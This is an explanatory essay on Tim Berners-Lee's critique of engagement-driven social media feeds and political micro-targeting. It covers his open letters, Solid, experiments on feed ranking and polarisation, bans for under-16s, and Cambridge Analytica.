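# Tim Berners-Lee on misinformation, social media harms and AI-driven manipulation

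## Who Berners-Lee is and how his criticism of the web developed

Tim Berners-Lee, born in London in 1955, is the British computer scientist who invented the World Wide Web. He conceived it in 1989 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, so that scientists could share information held on incompatible computers. A year later he wrote the first browser and the first web server. In 1994 he founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), where companies and researchers agree on the technical standards that let any browser open any page. His official W3C biography, *Tim Berners-Lee*, lists him as the consortium's emeritus director. He and Rosemary Leith founded the World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit that campaigned for online rights and affordable access from 2009 to 2024. He is now chief technology officer of Inrupt, which he and John Bruce launched in 2018 to develop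 uses for Solid, his protocol that lets people keep their personal data in stores they control.

Since 2017 Berners-Lee has argued that part of his invention manipulates the people who use it. He says that social networks use personal data to learn what will keep each user watching, and that advertisers and political campaigns use the same kind of data to decide what to show to whom. He has made this argument in open letters, most of them dated 12 March, the web's anniversary, and more recently in a memoir, in interviews and on stage. His view has changed over time, especially on whether the companies cause harm deliberately.

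### From closed networks to gatekeepers

Berners-Lee's earlier complaint about social networks was a technical one about locked-up data, and had little to do with how the sites affected people's opinions. In a 2010 essay, he named universality as the web's main design principle, meaning that people can put anything on the web, from any computer and in any language, and a link can point to anything. He argued that social networks broke this principle by walling off what their members posted.

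Berners-Lee's opinions first appeared in his letter for the web's 28th anniversary, *3 dark trends that could destroy the web* (2017). He named three worries: people had lost control of their personal data, misinformation spread too easily, and political advertising online had become nearly impossible to monitor. The letter was new in connecting these worries. Most people get their news through a handful of sites that earn money from clicks and choose what to show with algorithms that learn from the data they collect. Losing control of personal data therefore helps others spread falsehoods and target adverts.

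In *The Dysfunction of Social Networks*, Berners-Lee (2024) used "misinformation" for any case of people believing things that are not true, and "disinformation" for the cases that somebody causes on purpose, such as when a campaign plants an invented story. A profile is a record of one person's traits and behaviour, which companies assemble by linking that person's data across several services. He accepts profiles, since an application needs some picture of its user to be useful, but objects when somebody uses one to take advantage of the user.

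The remedies Berners-Lee proposed in 2017 were mild. He wanted the public to encourage Google and Facebook to continue their efforts against misinformation, and he opposed any central body that would decide what is true. He suggested subscriptions and very small payments as alternatives to advertising, and mentioned "data pods" in passing. He was firmest about government surveillance, which he wanted people to fight in court if necessary, and about the gap in the rules on political campaigning.

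A year later, Berners-Lee (2018) turned to the size of the companies. *The web is under threat. Join us and fight for it* describes a few dominant platforms as gatekeepers that control which ideas people see. He wrote that they keep that position by buying young competitors, hiring the best engineers and holding user data that no newcomer has. He argued that this concentration of power lets others "weaponise the web at scale", using fake accounts to stir up social tension and interfering in elections. This is plausible, since anyone who learns to game one very large platform reaches a very large audience. He also predicted that the next twenty years would be far less innovative than the last. That prediction now looks wrong, since ChatGPT appeared less than five years later, from a company that ran neither a search engine nor a social network.

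The 2018 letter also marks his turn towards regulation. He saw that companies built to maximise profit were making decisions about the public good, and thought that a legal framework with social objectives might ease the tension. He rejected as "myths" the ideas that advertising is the only possible business model online and that it is too late to change how platforms work. He argued that the web's problems were "bugs" that people had written into software and could fix.

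### Three sources of dysfunction

In *The web is 30 years old*, his 2019 letter for the web's thirtieth anniversary, Berners-Lee distinguished three sources of dysfunction and proposed a different remedy for each.

| Source of dysfunction | His examples | His remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, malicious intent | State-sponsored hacking, crime, online harassment | Laws and code that keep it to a minimum; nobody can eradicate it |
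| System design with perverse incentives, at the user's expense | Advertising revenue that rewards clickbait and viral misinformation | Redesign the systems so that the incentives change |
| Unintended consequences of well-meant design | The outraged and polarised tone of online discussion | Research into existing systems, then new models or adjustments |

Examples from his other writings fit each of these categories. The criminals in the 2018 letter who steal troves of personal data belong under malicious intent. Clickbait belongs under perverse incentives, because a publisher who may mean no harm still earns money from each click on a misleading link. Strava, an app that records runs and bicycle rides and displays its users' routes on a global heat map, is an example of well-meant design. Berners-Lee recounts in the 2024 essay that, during a Web Foundation project on online violence against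 women, women pointed out changes that would make them safer, including a way to opt out of that map, which Strava then added. The remedy he described in 2019 worked in this case because somebody studied the consequences and the company had little reason to resist.

Polarisation is harder to place in the table because Berners-Lee's explanation of it has changed. In 2019 he listed the angry tone of online discussion as an unintended consequence for researchers to look into. By the 2024 essay he was tracing anger and hate to how the AI systems behind feeds are trained. Companies usually train these systems for engagement, the user attention they can measure through clicks, replies, shares and time spent. This explanation moves the anger from the third row of the table to the second. He went further in Barcelona in March 2026, telling his audience, "When you put in the addictive algorithm, you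 do it deliberately," according to Nextgov's *The man who built the web wants to fix it* (2026).

The positions are compatible up to a point, because a company can choose to maximise the time people spend on its platform without choosing to make them angry. But if it carries on after learning that one leads to the other, the anger can't fairly be called "unintended". Seeing the harm as a choice also changes what Berners-Lee asks for. Research is a sensible response to accidental harm, but there is a stronger case for legislation when a company has chosen to continue. Since 2025 he has wanted addictive design outlawed.

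### The Contract for the Web

In between, Berners-Lee tried a voluntary agreement, the Contract for the Web. He presented it as a "Magna Carta for the web" at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon in November 2018, with more than 50 organisations already behind it, according to Benton Institute's *Tim Berners-Lee launches campaign to save the web from abuse*. A year of drafting and public comment followed. When the full text was released in November 2019, he warned of a "digital dystopia" if people failed to respond to the abuse of the web, as Common Dreams' *Contract for the Web* (2019) reported.

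The Contract for the Web has nine principles, three each for governments, companies and citizens. Governments should connect everyone, keep all of the internet available all of the time, and protect privacy. Companies should make access affordable, respect personal data, and "develop technologies that support the best in humanity and challenge the worst". Citizens should create and collaborate, build civil communities, and stand up for the web. By January 2020, more than 150 companies and non-profit organisations supported the contract, including Google, Facebook and Microsoft, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *A New Contract for the Web* (2020).

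The Contract for the Web (2019) set measurable targets for access: a gigabyte of mobile data for no more than 2% of average monthly income by 2025, and broadband within reach of at least 90% of citizens by 2030. It demanded little on manipulation, as Facebook's signing suggests. The principle closest to Berners-Lee's complaint about feeds is the one on supporting the best in humanity, which a company can endorse without changing what its feed rewards. On the web's 35th birthday, Berners-Lee wrote that the concerns he had raised five years earlier had grown worse.

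### From attention to intention

In the letter *Marking the Web's 35th Birthday*, Berners-Lee (2024) reduced his diagnosis to two connected issues. The first is the concentration of power, with each platform competing to keep users hooked and passively watching. The second is the market in personal data, which produces profiles detailed enough to let companies control the information people receive. He blamed corporate leadership for putting profit before the public good, and regulators for falling behind the technology. He also mentioned AI for the first time in these letters, saying it had made the existing problems worse.

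Berners-Lee also now had a name for the alternative he wanted, an "intention economy", in which services help people do what they set out to do. In the attention economy it would replace, businesses capture people's attention and sell it to advertisers. He said something like an intention economy already exists in the social networks Bluesky and Mastodon, which let groups form without depending on engagement, in the programmers' site GitHub, and in podcasts.

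Berners-Lee's technical contribution is Solid, a protocol under which each person keeps their data in a pod, short for "personal online data store", which Inrupt also calls a data wallet. Applications must request access to the data they use, and the owner can grant access to that part alone and withdraw it later. Because every application reads and writes data in the same way, the owner can also switch applications and keep the same data. Pods suit data that people knowingly provide, such as photographs and forms. Their protection is less obvious for data a site can observe directly, including location and the browser characteristics that identify a user, both of which Berners-Lee's own essay lists among the data used to build profiles.

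Solid may also have spread less widely than the letter suggests. Berners-Lee wrote in 2024 that every citizen of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, now had a pod, but two years later Nextgov described the Flemish government as one of several testing similar approaches. He has nonetheless made Solid a priority. In September 2024, Berners-Lee and Leith (2024) announced that the Web Foundation would close, partly so that he could concentrate on Solid.

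### The memoir and the appearances of 2026

*This Is for Everyone*, the memoir Berners-Lee wrote with Stephen Witt, came out in September 2025 and includes a new admission. According to a review by the physicist Tara Shears, he used to advise people to share good things and not go looking for bad ones, but had not reckoned with the "manipulative and coercive" algorithms of social networks. His advice fails when algorithms choose what people see. He also sees a gap in the web's design. In a passage quoted in *This is for everyone* (Dowbor, 2026), he observes that the web has standards for documents and links but no agreed one for data, and that social media companies stepped in. Solid is meant to supply the missing standard.

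Shears (2025), in *Tim Berners-Lee*, calls Berners-Lee an incurable idealist and "perhaps still a little naïve" for believing that everyone's values will align this time. The criticism fits the Contract for the Web, which depended on goodwill. It has less force against his call, in interviews around the book's publication, for a law that would bind companies whatever their values.

At the Barcelona talk in March 2026, he stressed that companies choose what their systems optimise for and can change that choice. On 3 June he told the news agency AFP in London that AI has no equivalent of W3C and that its developers lack the collaboration such a body would bring, as New Vision reported in *Tim Berners-Lee calls for AI to preserve 'original values' of web* (2026). He was also promoting Charlie, an AI assistant that Inrupt is building. Later that month, at the Dalkey Book Festival in Ireland,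 he warned about governments that switch off the internet in times of upheaval or war, according to Finn (2026), in *We have the power to change the internet for the better*.

### The part of the web he blames

Despite these criticisms, Berners-Lee said in Barcelona that he was "very positive" about "most of the web", though "some bits" disappoint him. When asked in September 2025 whether he regretted inventing it, he answered "No, on balance" and said he wanted only to "fix the pieces which are addictive", according to STV News' *Addictive algorithms should be illegal, says inventor of the world wide web*.

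Berners-Lee has drawn a map of the internet that puts X, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in a cluster labelled "manipulation", according to PC Gamer's *'We can fix the internet' says Tim Berners-Lee*, which draws on an interview he gave the Guardian in January 2026. He associates the cluster with disinformation, bad elections, addiction and polarisation. He makes the same distinction when discussing children, and would like parents to be able to buy a phone that has Wikipedia, messaging and the web but not the addictive feeds. He was undecided about Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, and pointed out that messaging services are useful.

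The size of the cluster depends on what one counts. A few services are a tiny part of a web with millions of sites, which supports his case for a narrow repair. But the same services are a large part of the web when measured by the hours people spend on them or by where people get their news, as he himself complained in his 2017 and 2018 letters. The map shows clearly where he thinks the fault lies, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the fault does.

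The boundary also shifts. Berners-Lee writes in the 2024 essay that when he first joined Instagram, it showed him posts by the friends and family he followed. It now offers him "amazing videos of amazing things and products", and he no longer finds it useful for keeping up with friends and family. He had also noticed Skype and WhatsApp beginning to suggest subjects and channels to follow. He wonders whether every social platform will drift towards the same model if holding attention is this profitable.

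## How feeds trained for engagement spread falsehood and anger

Berners-Lee traces most of the harm in his "manipulation" cluster to the feed, the stream of posts that a social network shows each user. He says platforms earn money from attention, so they train software to pick the posts that hold it. In his account, false and enraging posts hold attention well, and people who want money or influence learn to write more of them. Researchers have tested parts of this account on real users, and the results support his claim about anger better than his claim about falsehood.

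### How the loop works

In his 2017 letter *Three challenges for the web, according to its inventor*, published by the Web Foundation, Berners-Lee wrote that sites choose what to show by predicting what people will click. Misinformation can therefore spread "like wildfire" when it is surprising, shocking or suited to the reader's biases. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because click data doesn't record whether a story is true.

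*The Dysfunction of Social Networks* describes how people who write online content respond to the rewards for attracting visitors. Berners-Lee's example is a group of young people in Macedonia who made a living during the 2016 US election campaign from websites that carried Google adverts. They experimented with headlines and tweets to see which drew the most visitors. He writes that Google's advertising system was "training them what to say". By his account, the most profitable message was an invented claim that Hillary Clinton wanted Donald Trump to win.

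The example shows that people can spread political lies without caring about politics, since the Macedonians gained nothing from either result. It is weaker evidence about feeds, because the money came from adverts on the sites themselves, and a good false headline would have earned some of it from any page of links. A feed adds a much larger audience. Berners-Lee made this point in November 2024, when he said that the person who writes a toxic post is a small part of the system and that the fault may lie with the algorithm that showed it to two million people (Davies, 2024, *Web creator Sir Tim Berners-Lee says algorithms should be blamed for toxicity*).

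In his memoir, Berners-Lee points to an earlier cause, the web's lack of a standard for data. He writes that letting social media companies manage people's data turned users into "bundled products for advertising". In the passage that Dowbor quotes, Berners-Lee says this gives the companies "the incentive to build these manipulative algorithms".

This persuasively explains why users stay. A network that holds someone's contacts and history can make its feed worse without losing them, because leaving means starting again. In a Financial Times article marking 35 years of the web, Berners-Lee compared social networks with email, where people with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo accounts can all belong to the same group. According to Raymond Snoddy's column in The Media Leader, Berners-Lee wanted governments to require social networks to connect in the same way, or developers to build an alternative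 that people would come to prefer. But a data standard would not change the basic incentive. A network that sells adverts earns more when people stay longer, wherever they keep their data, and it can learn what holds them by tracking what they linger on.

### The objective as a choice

Berners-Lee's most practical claim is that companies could train the same kind of system to pursue something other than engagement. Training adjusts a system to make a number, called the objective, as large as possible. To see how much the choice of objective matters, suppose a network predicts how many of every 100 people who see a post will click on it, how many will reply angrily, and how users would rate the post's value to them from 0 to 10.

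| Invented post | Clicks | Angry replies | Engagement (clicks plus replies) | Value rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False report that the town's hospital will close | 12 | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| Insult aimed at the other party's voters | 6 | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| Guide to the hospital's new opening hours | 9 | 0 | 9 | 8 |

Ranking by engagement puts the false report first and the guide last, while ranking by value reverses the order, even with the same posts, users and predictions. If the company instead kept counting clicks but ignored angry replies, the feed would become less angry but not more truthful, because the guide would overtake the insult, 9 to 6, but the false report would stay on top with 12.

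In the example, a company might resist moving the guide into first place because it would lose seven interactions per 100 viewers in the most valuable position, a drop of more than 40%. In the 2024 essay, Berners-Lee suggests training feeds for constructive discussion, for exploring other cultures, or for meeting people slightly different from oneself (each a "Stretch Friend"). He accepts that companies would give up some income, but says these aims would "not completely destroy your revenue". He also wants companies to be open about the algorithms they use.

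Berners-Lee may underestimate the technical difficulty. He told Davies that "some coder" could simply tweak the training to make it healthier. Changing the objective is easy once there is a measure to replace engagement, but finding one is hard. Platforms can record enormous numbers of clicks without asking users anything, but they have to interrupt users to get value ratings. "Constructive discussion" is harder still to measure, because someone has to decide what counts as constructive.

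At his Barcelona talk in March 2026, Berners-Lee argued that designers have a choice, because Pinterest and TikTok are both social networks but one is "much more addictive than the other" (Catalan News, *Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee backs social media ban for under-16s*, 2026). The comparison is suggestive, but people also use the two services for different reasons, and some may use Pinterest only until they finish a project such as a new kitchen.

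### Experiments on real feeds

The best evidence that engagement ranking favours anger comes from Twitter, now X. In a preregistered analysis, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users with the newest tweets from the accounts those users followed. Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, against 38%. Users said the algorithm's political choices made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those tweets.

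Milli and colleagues then ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, which is close to the value column in the table. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the user's politics. That is a drawback for anyone who, like Berners-Lee, hopes a better feed would introduce people to different views.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing angrier posts makes people more hostile. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, they gave 1,256 volunteers a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up for some people and down for others. Participants who saw fewer such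 posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. The shift was small in each case, a little over two points on a 100-point scale, but the experiment was also short.

Together, the two experiments support Berners-Lee's mechanism, but experiments that test the whole mechanism have not found the same effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning on the algorithm raised engagement and moved users' opinions in a conservative direction on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. It had no significant effect on affective polarisation, meaning hostility between supporters of different parties.

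The most likely explanation is the size of the change. Piccardi and colleagues deliberately moved hostile posts as a group, while Twitter's algorithm raised the share of political tweets that were hostile by eight percentage points. A smaller change in what people see should have less effect on how they feel, perhaps too little for the X experiment to detect.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) found that switching tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months produced no significant change in polarisation. It was one of a set of studies carried out with Meta around the 2020 election. The 2026 paper suggests caution in treating this result as evidence that the feed is harmless, because a test that only removes the algorithm can miss effects it has already had.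 On X, turning the algorithm off did not undo the effect of turning it on, because people kept following the political accounts it had led them to.

The Meta results on falsehood fit Berners-Lee's argument less well. The chronological feed showed people less uncivil content on Facebook, as he would expect, but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, so Meta's ranking was evidently holding some of that content back. This does not refute his argument about training for clicks, since Meta also demoted posts that fact-checkers had rated false, and switching off a company's algorithm can remove such protections too.

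False stories can also spread without an algorithm promoting them. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter from 2006 to 2017 and found that people were 70% more likely to retweet false ones than true ones. Berners-Lee is right that falsehood attracts attention, but Twitter showed tweets in chronological order for most of that period, so readers were sharing false stories well before an algorithm selected them.

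### Trouble without a trained feed

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) took this objection further in *Can We Fix Social Media?* They built a simulated social network whose users were language models with political profiles taken from survey data. The users could post, repost and follow one another, and the network had no system trained to maximise engagement. Partisan echo chambers still formed, a small elite got most of the attention, and more extreme voices had an advantage. The researchers tried six remedies and got modest improvements at best. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme content.

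On this account, the problem starts when people repost things that provoke a reaction. Others discover and follow the original posters through those reposts, and the network grows around the most provocative people. If this is right, banning a certain kind of algorithm would leave much of the problem in place.

Berners-Lee gave a fair answer to this in his 2019 letter. He listed the outraged tone of online discussion as an unintended consequence of well-meant design, and a repost button is a good example of such design. But this answer is hard to reconcile with his later emphasis on deliberate choice. A legislator can forbid a company to train for addiction, but it is less clear what to forbid when the cause is a button that people like using. His 2019 remedy of research followed by redesign suits this part of the problem better than a prohibition.

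The simulation can't show how much of the problem that is, because language models learn from text that includes a great deal of social media, and the simulated users may simply be imitating people on existing platforms. The field experiments, which involved real users, show that changing the order of posts does make some difference.

Berners-Lee has gone further than this evidence supports. In the 2024 essay, he quotes a passage on the growing research linking platforms to polarisation, notes that Facebook denies the link, and concludes that it is "contended". But in September 2025, according to STV News, he told an interviewer that social media platforms cause polarisation in general and that there is "a lot of evidence" for this. The experiments show that hostile posts can increase hostility, but not that platforms caused most of that hostility.

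### Harm to teenagers

Berners-Lee puts damage to the mental health of children and teenagers alongside polarisation as "arguably the deepest harm to society". He has become firmer about this. In a September 2025 Guardian article, quoted in Slashdot's *Tim Berners-Lee Urges New Open-Source Interoperable Data Standard, Protections from AI*, he called algorithms "addictive by design and damaging to our teenagers' mental health".

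A 2024 World Health Organization report, cited by STV News, found that more than one in ten teenagers showed signs of problematic social media use, such as struggling to control it and suffering negative consequences. The figure doesn't measure how many of them the feeds have harmed, since some teenagers may turn to social media because they are already unhappy.

Berners-Lee is more careful about causes in his 2024 essay. He mentions suicides that families have traced to internet use, but also says that online resources and supportive friendships can improve mental health. He describes the harm of comparing oneself with friends and celebrities, which occurs on many platforms, "not just the addictive ones". Even a feed that isn't trained for engagement, such as one showing friends' holiday photographs in date order, could make a 14-year-old miserable.

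### From encouragement to prohibition

Berners-Lee's remedies have grown steadily tougher since March 2017, when he made mild proposals although he already thought the problem was deep. A month later he called for a complete rethink of the web to prevent spying and the spread of "nasty, mean ideas", according to Fortune's *Web Pioneer Tim Berners-Lee Bemoans Spread of “Nasty” Ideas on Social Media* (2017). After he turned towards regulation in 2018, he still called it a last resort in the Financial Times article, but said the industry's failure to act had made it necessary.

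In November 2024, Berners-Lee told Davies that governments could regulate a social media algorithm "if you can show mathematically that it polarises people". The X experiment of 2023 would not have met this demanding test. By September 2025 he had dropped the condition and proposed allowing social media platforms on the understanding that "the only thing you can't do is make them addictive". He repeated the demand in November 2025 in a New Scientist interview, published as *You have to specifically outlaw addictive systems* (Revell, 2025).

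Dropping the condition makes sense if addiction is a harm in its own right, because lawmakers could then act without waiting for researchers to agree about polarisation. But the new rule needs a definition of addiction. Berners-Lee observes in the 2024 essay that psychologists have been reluctant to apply the word "addiction" to behaviour, and a court would have to distinguish a feed that people can't stop using from one they just enjoy. Asked whether a ban was enforceable, he replied, "Well, you have to tell them it's illegal." A workable law would probably have to name particular features, or require companies to show what their systems optimise for.

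Berners-Lee considers regulation necessary but insufficient, because the design of a system shapes behaviour by default, according to notes on a January 2026 conversation published as *Mark Scott in Conversation with Sir Tim Berners-Lee* (2026).

### Bans for under-16s

Governments have moved faster on children than on feeds in general. Berners-Lee's position on age bans is unclear. He was undecided about Australia's ban in January 2026, and in March Catalan News reported that he had endorsed a ban for under-16s. But it quotes a milder remark, that some Australian children had found it "quite comforting" to play with friends without their phones. Ara's *The website creator advocates limiting social media access to those under 16* (2026) also presents him as favouring restrictions, but he told the developers in the audience, "Don't design it like TikTok." He seems to sympathise with the bans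 while also wanting companies to change the product.

On 15 June 2026, the British government announced that it would block platforms from offering their services to under-16s (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move*, 2026). The ban is due to take effect in 2027 and covers TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, Facebook, X and YouTube, but exempts messaging services and YouTube Kids (Washington Examiner, *Starmer announces social media ban for UK children under 16*, 2026). Berners-Lee also thinks children should keep messaging, but the plan is otherwise blunter than the restricted phone he has proposed, because it removes a child's access to whole platforms, including the useful parts.

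In *Is banning under-16s from social media protection or exclusion?*, Victoria Nash (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute objected that the ban could cut teenagers off from news, learning and support just as Britain prepares to let 16-year-olds vote. Amnesty International (2026) called the ban "the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription", arguing that the fault lies in platforms that are unsafe by design. Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Facebook for 15 years before becoming a whistleblower, argues in Nepali Times' *Social media age bans won't make children safer* that product-liability law should force companies to remove addictive features. Her proposal is close to Berners-Lee's and has the advantage that courts already know how to apply this kind of law.

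Early results from Australia give some support to critics of social media bans for under-16s. About 85% of under-16s there were still using social media, often with a false age or a fake profile, according to the University of Southampton's *Is a Social Media Ban for Under 16s a Panacea*. Six months in, it was unclear whether the ban was working, and Australia has since given its regulator stronger powers to enforce it.

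Other measures address platform design more directly. In July 2026, the British government proposed an overnight curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds and limits on infinite scrolling by default, both from spring 2027 (Stanciuc, *UK social media curfew proposed for older teens*, 2026). The same week, EU lawmakers called for platforms to turn off addictive features for children (Digital Journal, *Turn off addictive features on social media for children, say EU lawmakers*, 2026). Regulators can check such features much more easily than a training objective, but a feed that stops after 50 posts can still show the false hospital report first.

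Berners-Lee's 2024 condition left others to prove harm, usually researchers without access to the company's systems. The campaign for the EU Kids Act includes a demand to shift that burden to companies, which can run the experiments. In November, Prince Harry urged the EU to make companies prove that their apps are safe for children (Stanciuc, 2026, *Prince Harry opens Lost Screen Memorial and backs the EU Kids Act*).

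Australia has meanwhile gone beyond age limits. According to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026), its parliament passed online safety laws in November 2026 that include a provision on algorithms, after a campaign to make recommendation feeds opt-in, and the campaigners now want Britain to follow. An opt-in rule would protect adults as well as children, as Berners-Lee's proposal requires. The Meta and X experiments give reason for modest expectations, since people who left the algorithmic feed did not become less polarised, and on Facebook and Instagram they saw more from untrustworthy sources.

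## How personal profiles are used to target voters

Berners-Lee's complaint about manipulation is about both feeds and advertising. Micro-targeted advertising lets a campaign pay to show different adverts to small groups of people, using their profiles to choose who sees what. He objects to it in politics on the grounds that it lets a campaign make promises in secret and that it changes how people vote, though he often doesn't separate the two. The evidence that it changes votes is mixed, but the objection to secret promises doesn't depend on that evidence.

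### From data to advert

In the 2024 essay, Berners-Lee begins with "spying", his word for any retention of user data. This includes data people knowingly provide and data sites collect without their noticing, such as an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

Companies then work out which records belong to the same person. Someone may read about mortgages on one site and knee pain on another without giving their name to either, but their browser type, processor speed and typing rhythm form a signature that stays much the same from site to site. A company links the records into a profile, which it can expand with data from other firms or sell to an organisation that "may not be benevolent".

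Berners-Lee accepts that applications need profiles and that targeted adverts are more relevant. He objects when someone uses a profile to sell "products or ideas that are not good for the user". That test works well enough for a fraudulent loan but badly in politics, where people disagree about which ideas are good for voters.

Campaigns then choose an audience. Privacy International's *Emerging analysis explains how Trump campaign used Facebook's tools to target users* describes how a campaign uploaded a list of people to Facebook's Custom Audiences tool and Facebook found their accounts. Lookalike Audiences then found other users who resembled them, for example because they liked the same pages. The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, found that Vote Leave, which campaigned for Britain to leave the EU, gave personal data to a Canadian firm that built lookalike audiences this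 way. A campaign using these tools doesn't need to see anyone's Facebook profile, because Facebook does the matching and delivers the advert.

### Conflicting promises

In his 2017 letter, Berners-Lee wrote that targeting lets a campaign "say completely different, possibly conflicting things to different groups", and asked, "Is that democratic?" The 2024 essay adds that people in one group don't know what the others see. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

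1. A campaign can make conflicting promises to different groups.
2. Each group sees only its own promise and does not know about the others.
3. Voters, journalists and opponents can hold a campaign to its word only if they can compare its promises.
4. A campaign that targets its adverts can therefore make promises that nobody can hold it to.

Berners-Lee leaves the third premise unstated, although he comes close to it when he complains that online adverts are nearly impossible to monitor.

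Suppose a candidate for mayor shows commuters an advert promising a new bypass, and shows people who live along the route an advert promising to protect the fields it would cross. She can't keep both promises. If she had put them on posters, the local newspaper would soon have noticed the contradiction. On Facebook in 2016, the commuters would have learned of the other advert only by chance.

If all 5,500 people had already decided how to vote, the adverts would have changed no votes, but the candidate would still have deceived one of the groups, and the townspeople still could not have judged her on what she had said. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, made a similar distinction in 2018. She wrote that "we may never know" whether targeting had swayed anyone in the Brexit referendum or the US election, but that hidden targeting must still be "transparent and lawful",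 as quoted in Society for Computers and Law's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018).

The first premise is too broad, because a candidate can talk to commuters about buses and to parents about schools without contradicting herself. Politicians did this on doorsteps long before the web. In the letter and the essay, Berners-Lee names no campaign that made contradictory promises.

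The second premise was truer in 2016 than it is now. According to *Can online political targeting be rendered transparent?*, Google, Facebook and Twitter each opened a public archive of political adverts in 2018, so a journalist could look for both of the mayor's adverts. The archives help only if somebody looks in time and the platform has recognised the adverts as political.

### The 50,000 variations

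To support his point about monitoring, Berners-Lee's 2017 letter cites "one source" as saying that Facebook carried as many as 50,000 variations of adverts every day during the 2016 US election. Engadget's *Trump's Facebook focus helped him win the election* (2016) summarised a Wired story which reported that Donald Trump's digital team ran between 40,000 and 50,000 variants a day. That story is probably where the figure comes from, in which case it would describe one campaign and not the whole election.

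Later counts of the Trump campaign's ad variations are higher. The campaign ran 175,000 on the day of the final debate, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Trump campaign’s embrace of Facebook shows company’s growing reach in elections* (2017). Over the whole campaign it ran 5.9 million, against 66,000 for Hillary Clinton, according to an internal Facebook paper described in Benton Institute's *Trump’s Campaign Said It Was Better at Facebook. Facebook Agrees*.

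The little that is known about the content of these variants suggests that many tested format. Engadget mentions that the team learned whether subtitles would help. According to the Facebook paper, the campaign rapidly tested versions and spread those that got the most engagement, and 84% of Trump's budget went on adverts asking people to do something, such as donate. Combining 20 videos, 25 headlines, 10 background colours and 5 buttons, each with and without subtitles, makes 50,000 versions of what could be a single message.

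No published count seems to separate such tests from messages tailored to particular voters. The number therefore doesn't measure how much tailoring took place, although it appears in the letter straight after a sentence about "individual adverts targeted directly at users". It better supports Berners-Lee's point about monitoring, because in 2016 an outsider had no practical way of checking whether one of the 50,000 contained a promise that contradicted the rest.

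### Cambridge Analytica

The British consultancy Cambridge Analytica, part of the SCL group, followed almost every step in the chain Berners-Lee described. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, ran a personality quiz app on Facebook. About 300,000 people used it, but the app also collected data about their friends, and Facebook put the total at up to 87 million people.

According to the ICO, Kogan used the quiz results and the pages people liked to predict their personalities. His company then supplied SCL with data on about 30 million American voters, which SCL matched to electoral rolls and commercial data by name, date of birth and location. SCL scored voters on traits such as partisanship and looked for clusters of similar people whom a campaign could target.

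The ICO investigated for three years and found SCL's methods fairly ordinary. The company relied mainly on free, widely used software. It claimed in its marketing to have more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought might be an exaggeration. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data it had used to train the models, and some of its staff doubted them.

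The ICO concluded that Kogan's data could not have played a part in Brexit, because the data he gave SCL concerned American voters. Cambridge Analytica did only limited work on membership data from UKIP, a party that wanted Britain to leave the EU. The regulator suspected that some of the data had informed advertising in the 2016 US presidential election, but it couldn't establish which data, if any, was used in which part of a campaign.

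Berners-Lee writes in the 2024 essay that the scandal made the public realise that targeted advertising "had led to people being manipulated". Facebook paid a £500,000 penalty to the ICO, whose findings support him on how easily personal data is passed on but do not show that the adverts worked.

### Does targeting change votes?

The most useful test of microtargeting is an experiment by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, published in PNAS in 2023 and summarised in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. The researchers showed video adverts about an immigration bill or a universal basic income to more than 23,000 people, to learn which advert persuaded whom. They then showed about 5,000 others the best advert overall, one picked at random, or one that a model had chosen to suit the viewer.

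Choosing each person's advert by a single characteristic, such as their party, was up to 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best advert. If the best advert moved support by 3 percentage points, a 70% advantage would mean about 5. Adding more characteristics, up to four, did not make the adverts more persuasive. This is awkward for Berners-Lee, because a campaign can learn someone's party without tracking how they type.

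The advantage also varied with the subject. On immigration, targeting was more than twice as persuasive as the best single message, according to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, but it did much less in a second study that tried to shift underlying beliefs. The experiments measured support for policies, not votes, among people who had agreed to watch. David Rand, one of the researchers, summed up targeting as "clearly not mind control". He points out that a shop can see whether an advert sold something, while a campaign rarely learns how anyone voted and so has little information for improving its targeting.

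Newer trials mostly use messages written by AI, and their results conflict. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found that matching adverts to personality made them slightly more persuasive, while *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for tailored messages over one generic message.

Research on real elections has found larger effects, but with weaker designs. According to the University of Warwick's *Facebook political advertising boosted Trump turnout by up to ten per cent*, targeted Facebook adverts made previously non-aligned voters at least five percentage points more likely to vote for Trump in 2016, but had no effect on the Clinton vote. Nobody assigned those adverts at random, so the campaign may have been reaching people already moving towards Trump.

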